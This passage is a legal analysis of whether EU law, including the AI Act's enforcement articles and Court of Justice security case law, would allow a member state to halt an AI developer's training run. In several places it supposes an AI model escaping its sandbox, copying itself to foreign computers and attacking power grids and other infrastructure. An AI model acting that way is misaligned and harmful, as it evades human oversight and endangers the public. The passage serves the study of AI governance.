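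Finally, some duties start before release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that a provider has to inform the Commission once it knows that a model it is developing will be among the most advanced. The provider also has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the strongest capabilities. How this fits with Article 2(8) is not obvious. The duties probably apply because the company intends to sell the model, and require it to prepare during training. Either way, the Commission should often know about a large training run before the model is finished, but this does not give it the power to stop the run.

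### The Commission's powers over models

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the Commission and the member states share enforcement. For general-purpose models, however, Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the relevant chapter and entrusts the work to its AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 88.

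Article 88 also says that the Commission entrusts these tasks to the AI Office "without prejudice to" the division of competences between the Union and the states. A government might quote this phrase, but it only preserves the competences the Treaties already give the states, so it adds nothing to the national security clause. A developer could argue that a national order usurps the Commission's exclusive powers. That would be true of an order enforcing the Act's own duties, such as the duty to assess risks. An order under a national security statute enforces something else, though a judge might be suspicious if the government had described the same concern in different words.

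The strongest of the Commission's powers is in Article 93. In the European Commission's *Article 93*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with its basic duties, such as documentation;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

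Under Article 101, the Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover on a provider that does not comply with its request. The Commission says it prefers technical discussions with providers and may use these powers where discussions are not enough.

Article 93 does not mention training. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model only if it is already on the market. Its power to demand mitigation is more flexible, and it could arguably require a pause if a company kept training a model it already sold and the further training made the model dangerous. It is hard to find a legal basis in the Act for pausing the training of a new model that nobody outside the company has used.

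The Commission can therefore take a model off the market but has almost no power to stop a company from making one. A government that fears the training run, because the model may escape before anybody sells it, can argue with some justification that the EU has no equivalent of a halting order. Its position would be stronger than Ireland's in Campus Oil, because the common rules on oil at least reduced the risk Ireland faced, while those on AI hardly address the risk from training.

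### How a state can raise the alarm

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act in each member state, have more power over AI systems than over models. If an AI system on the national market presents a risk and the company does not correct it, Article 79 lets the authority provisionally restrict or withdraw the system, and the Commission can review the measure. Article 79 is the kind of safeguard clause that Article 114(10) of the TFEU requires in appropriate cases.

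The Digital Omnibus took away much of this power over AI developers. The new Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. Member states still supervise some areas, including critical infrastructure, AI in regulated products and systems that courts use. They also supervise most other companies that use the developer's systems. A national authority can therefore still act against a power company that uses another company's chatbot to run its control room.

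| What worries the state | Who enforces the Act | What a national authority can do under it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model in training | The Commission, but mainly through the duty to notify | No formal step designed for this case |
| A general-purpose model on the market | The Commission | Ask the Commission to use its powers |
| A developer's own system, built on its own model | The AI Office, with exceptions | Send a reasoned request to the AI Office |
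| Another company's system, built on the developer's model | Usually the national authority | Investigate, and restrict or withdraw the system |

Neither kind of request suits an emergency. Under Article 88(2), a market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its tasks under the Act, but the Commission has no deadline to answer. An intelligence service is not normally a market surveillance authority, so it would have to persuade one to make the request.

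In its request to the AI Office about a developer's own system, the authority must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions of the Act that it suspects the company of infringing. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it intends to act. A 90-day halting order issued on the day of the request could expire a month before the AI Office replied. A state could not use this procedure against a model that it feared was dangerous but that broke no rule of the Act.

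A formal complaint is no substitute, because the channel for complaints about models is for companies that build their own systems on somebody else's model, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). In practice, a minister would telephone the Commission, which might respond much faster than the Act requires. But if the danger came from a new model in training, the Commission could do little more than ask questions and try to persuade the developer to stop.

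### An unreleased model in training

During a new model's first training run, the only AI Act duties that apply are those that prepare for its release. Nothing in the Act authorises a state to halt the run, and apart from the wording of recital 1 nothing forbids it. To challenge a halt, the developer would have to rely mainly on the Treaty freedoms, especially establishment and services, along with the Charter.

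This makes the developer's case weaker than Elisa's, because the Act's only rules for a new training run are some duties to notify and prepare. The case is stronger if the run continues a model that the developer already sells, because the Act then covers the model and reserves its supervision to the Commission. It would be stronger still if the state ordered the company to withdraw that model from the market. The state would then be doing under national law what Article 93 empowers the Commission to do, and binding articles would support recital 1.

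## Would a halting order fall outside EU law?

A developer challenging a halting order would have to argue from Court of Justice decisions on other security measures, none of which involved an AI company. In two of the cases below, Elisa Eesti and the Lithuanian procurement dispute, only an Advocate General has given an opinion so far.

| Case | Who received the order | What they had to do | Threat the state claimed | Did EU law apply? | Did the measure survive? |
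|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus Oil (1984) | Fuel importers in Ireland | Buy up to 35% of their needs from the Irish refinery | A fuel shortage | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| ZZ (2013) | A French citizen living in Britain | Stay out of the country | Terrorism | Yes | Only if Britain disclosed the essence of its case |
| Commission v Austria (2018) | Nobody; ministries used one printer without a tender | Nothing | Leaks of confidential data, unreliable supply | Yes | No |
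| Privacy International (2020) | Phone companies | Send everyone's data to the intelligence agencies | Terrorism and other threats to national security | Yes | No |
| La Quadrature du Net (2020) | Phone and internet companies | Store everyone's data | Terrorism and crime | Yes | Only during a serious threat and for a limited time |
| B.K. (2021) | A Slovenian soldier | Stand guard | None in particular | Not to military operations or training | Left to the Slovenian court |
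| SpaceNet (2022) | German internet providers | Store most customers' data for up to ten weeks | Serious crime, specific security risks | Yes | No |
| Xella (2023) | The buyer of a Hungarian quarry | Give up the purchase | Less secure supplies of gravel, sand and clay | Yes | No |
| Protectus (2024), Slovak clearance | A Slovak company | Give up access to Slovak secrets | Suspected links with crime | No | The Court did not examine it |
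| Protectus (2024), EU certificate | The same company | Give up access to EU secrets | The same | Yes | Left to the Slovak court |
| Elisa Eesti (Opinion, 2026) | An Estonian mobile operator | Stop using Huawei radio equipment by set dates | Chinese influence over the network | Yes | Left to the Estonian court |
| Autovici and Skinest Baltija (Opinion, 2026) | Two bidders in Lithuania | Stay out of a public contract | Ties with hostile foreign entities | General principles only | Only after an individual assessment |

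EU law applied whenever a state told a private company how to run its business. Most of the states that lost had a serious aim but went further than that aim required. The British and German measures covered nearly every phone user, and Austria skipped a tender that would have protected its security equally well. Only Hungary lost because the Court did not consider the interest itself serious enough.

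A halting order would be narrower than the data laws, because it would name one company, but it would burden that company more than any measure in the table. Elisa has to replace part of its network and Xella had to give up one purchase, while the developer would have to stop its main work. The number of defeats in the last column is a poor guide to a government's chances, because companies seldom go to court over security orders they expect a judge to uphold.

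### The argument for the broad reading

A government that wanted to keep a halting order out of EU law would start with the words "sole responsibility" in the national security clause. The sentence before the clause already obliges the Union to respect the states' task of safeguarding national security. The government would argue that the clause must therefore add something, and that it stops anyone else, including judges in Luxembourg, from second-guessing the state. Governments have not given up on this reading. MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026) reports a Danish ministry's warning that the Estonian case could affect Denmark's own telecoms security law and national risk assessments.

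The government would add that the 2020 data rulings interpreted a single privacy directive, and that no comparable legislation governs a company training a new model. It could also point to the scale of the danger. The attacks that France cited in 2021 to justify its data storage had killed seven people. An AI system that shut down power and water across a country could kill thousands, and a state that let such a system escape might be unable to correct the mistake. It is hard to believe that the member states agreed to a proportionality test that could prevent them from ensuring their own survival.

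The argument from the wording is weaker than it looks, because the clause still has an effect on the Court's reading. It leaves each state to decide what threatens it and how well it wants to protect itself, and in B.K. the Court refused to review a state's choice of military operations. A state can have sole responsibility for its national security and still have to follow EU law. The clause also doesn't outrank the freedoms, because the two Treaties have the same legal value. MediaLaws quotes the EU lawyers Hartley and Tridimas as saying that Article 4(2) ranks no higher than other constitutional provisions of the Treaties.

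The Court has also applied the mere-fact rule outside privacy law. ZZ concerned the free movement of citizens, B.K. concerned working time, and Protectus concerned the EU's own secrets. The rule itself comes from cases about customs duties on military equipment.

The scale of the danger is the government's best argument, but it does not by itself exempt the order from judicial review, because the Court can review war measures too. The states considered the worst emergencies when they wrote the 1957 treaty, and even for war they chose a special article with a special procedure before the Court. Judicial review also need not delay the government in an emergency, because no EU rule makes it wait for a judge, so it can stop the training run the same night and defend the order later.

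Part of the government's case still holds, because the mere-fact rule matters only if some EU rule applies to the order. In Protectus, the Court held that the Charter did not apply to Slovakia's own security clearance because the EU had no general rules on national secrets. The EU also has almost no rules on unreleased models, so the developer would have to show that one of the Treaty freedoms covers its situation. The Court has not yet used those freedoms alone to review a national security order that stops a company's main business. The question from Tallinn about the free movement of goods came close to raising this issue, but Advocate General Ćapeta did not answer it in that form.

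### Which EU rules the developer could use

A company with customers in other member states would most naturally rely on the freedom to provide services. In Alpine Investments (1995), the Netherlands had banned financial firms from cold-calling potential customers, and the Court held that the ban restricted services to customers abroad even though it came from the firm's own government. The government would reply that training a model is not yet a service, and that a 90-day delay affects future customers only remotely. The Court disregards effects that are "too uncertain and indirect", as it did in Graf (2000), where a German who worked in Austria complained that he lost a payment by resigning to take a job in Germany. A developer would have a good answer if it had signed contracts for the new model, but would struggle if it had announced nothing.

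Freedom of establishment gives the developer a stronger argument. In CaixaBank France (2004), France had banned all banks from paying interest on current accounts. French banks had to obey the same rule, but the Court found that it restricted the French subsidiary of a Spanish bank by taking away one of the newcomer's best ways of winning customers. An order to stop training would restrict a developer much more than that ban restricted the bank.

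Ownership matters here. The developer in the hypothetical case has shareholders in other member states, and if one of them controls it, the freedom of establishment applies. An American company that owns its subsidiary in the halting state directly, with no company in another member state in between, has no such link and would need to rely on services. An American company that owns it through a Dutch holding company could argue as Xella did. (A developer with only local owners and local customers would have no EU case, but it is hard to imagine a general-purpose AI model that sells in only one country.)

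Once a freedom applies, the Charter applies too, because the Court held in Pfleger (2014), a case about gambling machines in Austria, that a state relying on an exception to a freedom must respect the Charter. The developer could then invoke the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and the right to an effective remedy. Almost everything therefore depends on the link to another member state, and the government's lawyers should contest that link before they spend much time on Article 4(2).

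The AI Act would add little, because its binding articles leave unreleased models largely alone, whatever recital 1 suggests.

EU law would very probably apply to the hypothetical order, then, and the government would have to justify it.

### What kind of harm the state fears

A government might order a halt because it fears that the model will break into other computers and copy itself there. If the targets include the power grid, hospitals and the payment system, the harm could seriously destabilise the country's fundamental structures, which is the Court's test for national security. The harm probably doesn't have to be intended, though the Court has not said so. If the likely result is a handful of hacked companies, as in the 2026 test incidents, the harm is closer to ordinary computer crime. The state could still invoke public security, but this less serious aim would make such a severe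 order harder to justify.

Other fears about AI fit neither category well. A model that puts translators out of work or copies novelists' style does not threaten a basic function of the state. Since a halting order need not treat foreign companies differently, the government could invoke unlisted public-interest reasons, such as protecting workers or consumers. But a court would almost certainly find a complete halt excessive for those purposes. Election manipulation is harder to classify. An isolated batch of fake videos is a matter for electoral law, but a campaign that made a credible vote impossible would threaten constitutional structures.

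As with the cracked dam, a careful government would plead public security as well as national security. But a complete halt is so drastic that perhaps only national security could justify it.

### A grave but uncertain danger

The Court allowed general data storage for national security only in the face of a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" (CJEU, *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation*, 2020). In G.D. the Court explained that this requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances". This test works reasonably well for terrorism, because police can usually point to a suspect, a message or a purchase. But even the people building a new AI model may not know what it can do before training ends.

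EU law has dealt with scientific uncertainty through the precautionary principle, mostly in cases about food and medicine. In National Farmers' Union (1998), British farmers challenged the EU's ban on exports of British beef, which followed evidence that a cattle disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. The Court upheld the ban, although the science was unfinished and some of the cattle were surely healthy. It held that the EU institutions may take protective measures without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent.

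The Court set limits on the principle in Commission v Denmark (2003). Denmark allowed foods with added vitamins and minerals only if its population needed those nutrients. The Court accepted that a state may restrict a product while the studies remain inconclusive, if the risk, should it materialise, would probably cause real harm. But the state must first identify the possible harm and assess how probable and how serious it is, using the best and most recent research. Denmark lost because it had refused such products systematically instead of assessing each one. In Pfizer (2002), the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed but held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk.

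The Court does not seem to have applied the precautionary principle to a national security measure, and the Treaty mentions the principle only for environmental policy. However, there is no good reason to confine it to cases about products such as beef and vitamins. In Artegodan (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the General Court described it as a general principle that covers safety as well as health and the environment. A government defending a halting order should plead it.

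The precautionary principle might not help the government as much as it hopes, because the concrete circumstances required in G.D. and the risk assessment required in Commission v Denmark exclude much the same hypothetical risks. A state may act without knowing that the harm will happen, but it must have some evidence of the particular danger. The beef ban was based on cases of illness in people and cattle. For an AI model, comparable evidence might be a test in which an early version broke out of its isolated environment, or an incident involving the previous model that the developer could not explain.

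Courts ask for evidence before they weigh the interests because a calculation based on an unsupported probability can justify almost any order. Suppose that a training run has a 1% chance of causing a blackout that costs 20 billion euros. The expected loss is 200 million euros, twice the 100 million that a halt might cost the developer, so the halt looks worthwhile. But if the feared disaster is large enough, the same calculation justifies a halt on a one-in-a-million chance, and even a permanent halt at every laboratory. The demand for concrete circumstances prevents an order from resting on a probability that nobody can substantiate.

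This rule may require a state to wait for a warning sign, and some dangers may give none. A government that believes it could not recover from a first AI escape has good reason to object to the test in G.D., which the Court designed for a case about phone records and murder. Under the precautionary rulings, such a government has more room to act, because the Court considers how likely and how severe the harm is and does not require that something has already gone wrong. If a halting order came before the Court, the choice between these two approaches could matter more than the national security clause.

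A more recent ruling, Fidenato (2017), limits states' use of the precautionary principle where EU legislation already covers the subject. Italy had banned a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised, and prosecuted farmers who grew it anyway. EU food law let states take emergency measures if the product was evidently likely to pose a serious risk, and the Court held that Italy could not replace this condition with the looser precautionary principle. A state that acted against an AI system already on the market would face the same limit, because the AI Act has its own procedures for dangerous systems. The Act has none for a model in training, so Fidenato would not block a halting order.

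### Duration, review and compensation

The government would first need a statute, because Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any restriction on a right to be provided for by law. A minister's order without one would fail on that point, however good the evidence. An old emergency law might be enough if a developer could tell from it, perhaps with a lawyer's help, that the state might stop its work and under what conditions.

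Ninety days is short compared with the year for which France stores phone data, but the government should be able to explain why it chose 90. The best reason would be a task that takes that long, such as independent testing of the half-trained model. According to Mondaq, Advocate General Biondi would require the authorities to set the length of each exclusion from public contracts individually and review it periodically. The rules for a halt should be at least as strict. If the testers finish on day 40 and find nothing, the government should lift the order the next day, and if it wants another 90 days, it should have new results to justify them. Similarly, EU food law makes precautionary measures provisional and requires their review within a reasonable time.

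Biondi also wants companies to be able to present evidence. An AI developer would normally be the best source of evidence on its own model, so hearing it first would help the state too. The government could issue the order without hearing the developer first if a warning would defeat the order, for example because the developer might copy the model to a foreign server. In Kadi, the Court accepted that authorities may freeze a suspect's money without telling him beforehand, but they must then give him the reasons quickly.

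The judge would see the secret evidence and focus on whether the state's explanations make sense, and the developer would learn the essence of the evidence. National law must also allow a temporary remedy. In Factortame (1990), a challenge by fishing boat owners to a British statute, the Court held that a national court must be able to suspend even an act of parliament while it decides whether EU law forbids it. The developer could therefore ask for the order to be suspended within days, though it would probably fail unless the government's evidence was clearly weak.

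A developer that fails to overturn a halting order may still seek compensation. The CJEU's *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026) summarises her view that the burden of a restriction may be disproportionately heavy "even if necessary". So the state may be right to halt the training and still owe the developer compensation. The developer's claim would be weaker if it could have foreseen the order. If parliament had passed a law on halting orders two years earlier, for example, the developer could have negotiated a data centre contract that suspended the rent during a halt. A developer that receives the first such order under a vague emergency law has a better claim.

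### War, disturbances and arms

Governments whose Article 4(2) arguments fail sometimes turn to the emergency provisions of the TFEU. Article 347 covers measures that a state takes during serious internal disturbances that affect law and order, during war or serious international tension that amounts to a threat of war, or to carry out obligations it has accepted to maintain peace and international security. States must consult each other to keep these measures from damaging the internal market. If the measures distort competition, Article 348 requires the Commission to examine with the state how to adjust them. The Commission or another member state can also sue directly, without the usual warning letters, if it thinks a state is misusing these powers or those in Article 346. The Court rules on these cases in private.

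The only real test came when Greece imposed an embargo on the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia on 16 February 1994, three years after that country became independent (Vanhamme 1994, *Order of the Court in Case C-120/94 R*). Greece stopped goods travelling to and from its neighbour, especially through the port of Thessaloniki, but let food and medicine pass. It did so because the new state would not give up the name "Macedonia" or remove from its flag the star of Vergina, which Greece considers its own symbol. The Commission thought that Greece was misusing what is now Article 347, and sued in April.

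In June the Court refused to suspend the embargo while the case continued, because the Commission had not shown that the embargo would cause serious and irreparable harm in the meantime. Advocate General Jacobs gave his Opinion in April 1995. He thought that judges have hardly any legal criteria for deciding whether a threat of war exists, and that the Court should look at the situation as Greece saw it and intervene only if that view was wholly unreasonable. He did not find it wholly unreasonable, given the war elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia, and he proposed that the Court rule against the Commission.

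Jacobs was much stricter about internal disturbances. Greece had pointed to the strength of public feeling, but he thought the provision required something close to a total collapse of internal security. Greece lifted the embargo after the two countries reached an agreement that autumn, and the Commission withdrew its case before the Court decided it.

Article 347 could not justify the hypothetical halting order. It covers measures taken "in the event of" disturbances, whereas a government that halts a training run is trying to prevent them. The government could rely on Article 347 if an AI system had already blacked out several cities and the police had lost control of the streets, but by then a halt would probably not be the main measure.

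The other grounds are more promising in unusual cases. If a foreign power threatened to bomb a data centre unless training stopped, a government that halted the run, whether to give in or to calm the crisis, could plead a threat of war, and on Jacobs's approach a court would rarely contradict it. If a treaty or a UN Security Council decision one day banned training models above a certain size, a halt that carried out that obligation would fit the last ground in Article 347. Even then, the Court could still review the halt, because it held in Kadi that this provision does not permit any departure from the principles of liberty, democracy and respect for human rights.

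Article 346 lets a state take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests if they are connected with making or trading arms, munitions and war material. The measures may not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. In 1958 the Council drew up the list of products the article covers, without AI models in mind, but a later EU directive on defence procurement encourages reading the list broadly as technology changes.

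The "specifically military" condition is harder to meet. For years, Italy bought Agusta helicopters for its police, fire brigade and coast guard without a tender, arguing that the armed forces might also use them. In Commission v Italy (2008), the Court rejected this argument because the civilian use was certain and the military use was not. A general-purpose AI model that writes sales letters for thousands of companies is in the same position, even if it can also find flaws in an enemy's software, so Article 346 could not justify an order against its developer.

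### Other facts, other results

The weakest order would rest on a general fear of future systems. If a minister halted the country's largest laboratory because many scientists warn that AI could one day escape human control, EU law would apply and the developer should win. The warnings may be right, but they describe a general and permanent risk, like murder in G.D., and do not single out the halted training run. A state that takes them seriously would do better to require by law that every developer of very large models assess its risks before training. Such a law could rest on a careful study of the whole field, and the state could later halt a developer for failing to comply.

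The result changes if investigators find that a model is attacking infrastructure. Engineers at the national grid might trace a series of break-ins to the laboratory's data centre, and the security service might confirm that the model in training is responsible. A short halt would then very likely survive a legal challenge, because the threat is specific and present, it concerns a service that the whole country depends on, and a judge can follow the evidence. The government would still have to show that stopping the training helps. If the model had already copied itself to computers in four other countries, the halt alone would not end the attacks, and the government would need to explain what it adds, for example that it keeps new versions of the model from joining in. The developer would have little hope of compensation.

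If a laboratory works only for the armed forces, the government is almost completely exempt from EU law. If the state is the customer, it can often end the contract, or withdraw the laboratory's clearance to handle state secrets without having to comply with the Charter, as Slovakia did. If it also wants to order a halt, it can invoke Article 346, as long as the model really is military equipment. The state would still have to show that it needed the exception, which Austria failed to do in its own case, but it would probably win.

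EU law applies even in this field. The EU has rules on sending military goods, software and technology from one member state to another, and a directive published on 3 November 2026 extended them. National Law Review's *EU Defence Transfers and Procurement* explains that each state must offer more general licences for such transfers but keeps its own licence conditions and export policy. So if the laboratory trained a targeting model for a neighbouring country's army, the laboratory's own government could refuse the export licence, but it would be applying EU legislation when it did so. The order to stop training would remain a matter for Article 346.

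The state might also take over the laboratory and run it. Article 345 of the TFEU leaves each state free to choose between public and private ownership, and once civil servants run the data centre, a decision to pause training does not regulate anyone else's business. The national security clause would probably protect that decision, but the takeover itself would not get the same protection. In Essent (2013), on a Dutch ban on private ownership of energy networks, the Court held that rules on ownership must still respect the free movement of capital. A takeover also deprives the owner of property, which requires fair compensation, and in 2019 the Court found that Hungary had breached EU law by cancelling private rights over farmland without paying for them. To avoid later review of a 90-day halt, a government would therefore have to justify a far harsher measure. If it kept selling the model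 to civilian customers, competition law and the AI Act would apply to it as to any other provider.

Finally, an order may serve industrial policy as well as security. Suppose the halted laboratory belongs to a German group, and a local competitor, partly owned by the government, is six months behind. The Court held in Campus Oil that once security justifies a measure, it does not matter that the measure also serves economic aims. But the government could lose if it acts inconsistently. In Hartlauer (2009), Austria limited new dental clinics but not group practices that did the same work, and the Court did not accept that the limit really served public health. If the local competitor is training a similar model with similar safeguards and the government leaves it alone, the German group will challenge the difference in treatment. The government could still win if it can justify the difference,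 for example with test results that differ between the two models, but the order should fail if the only difference is who owns the laboratory.
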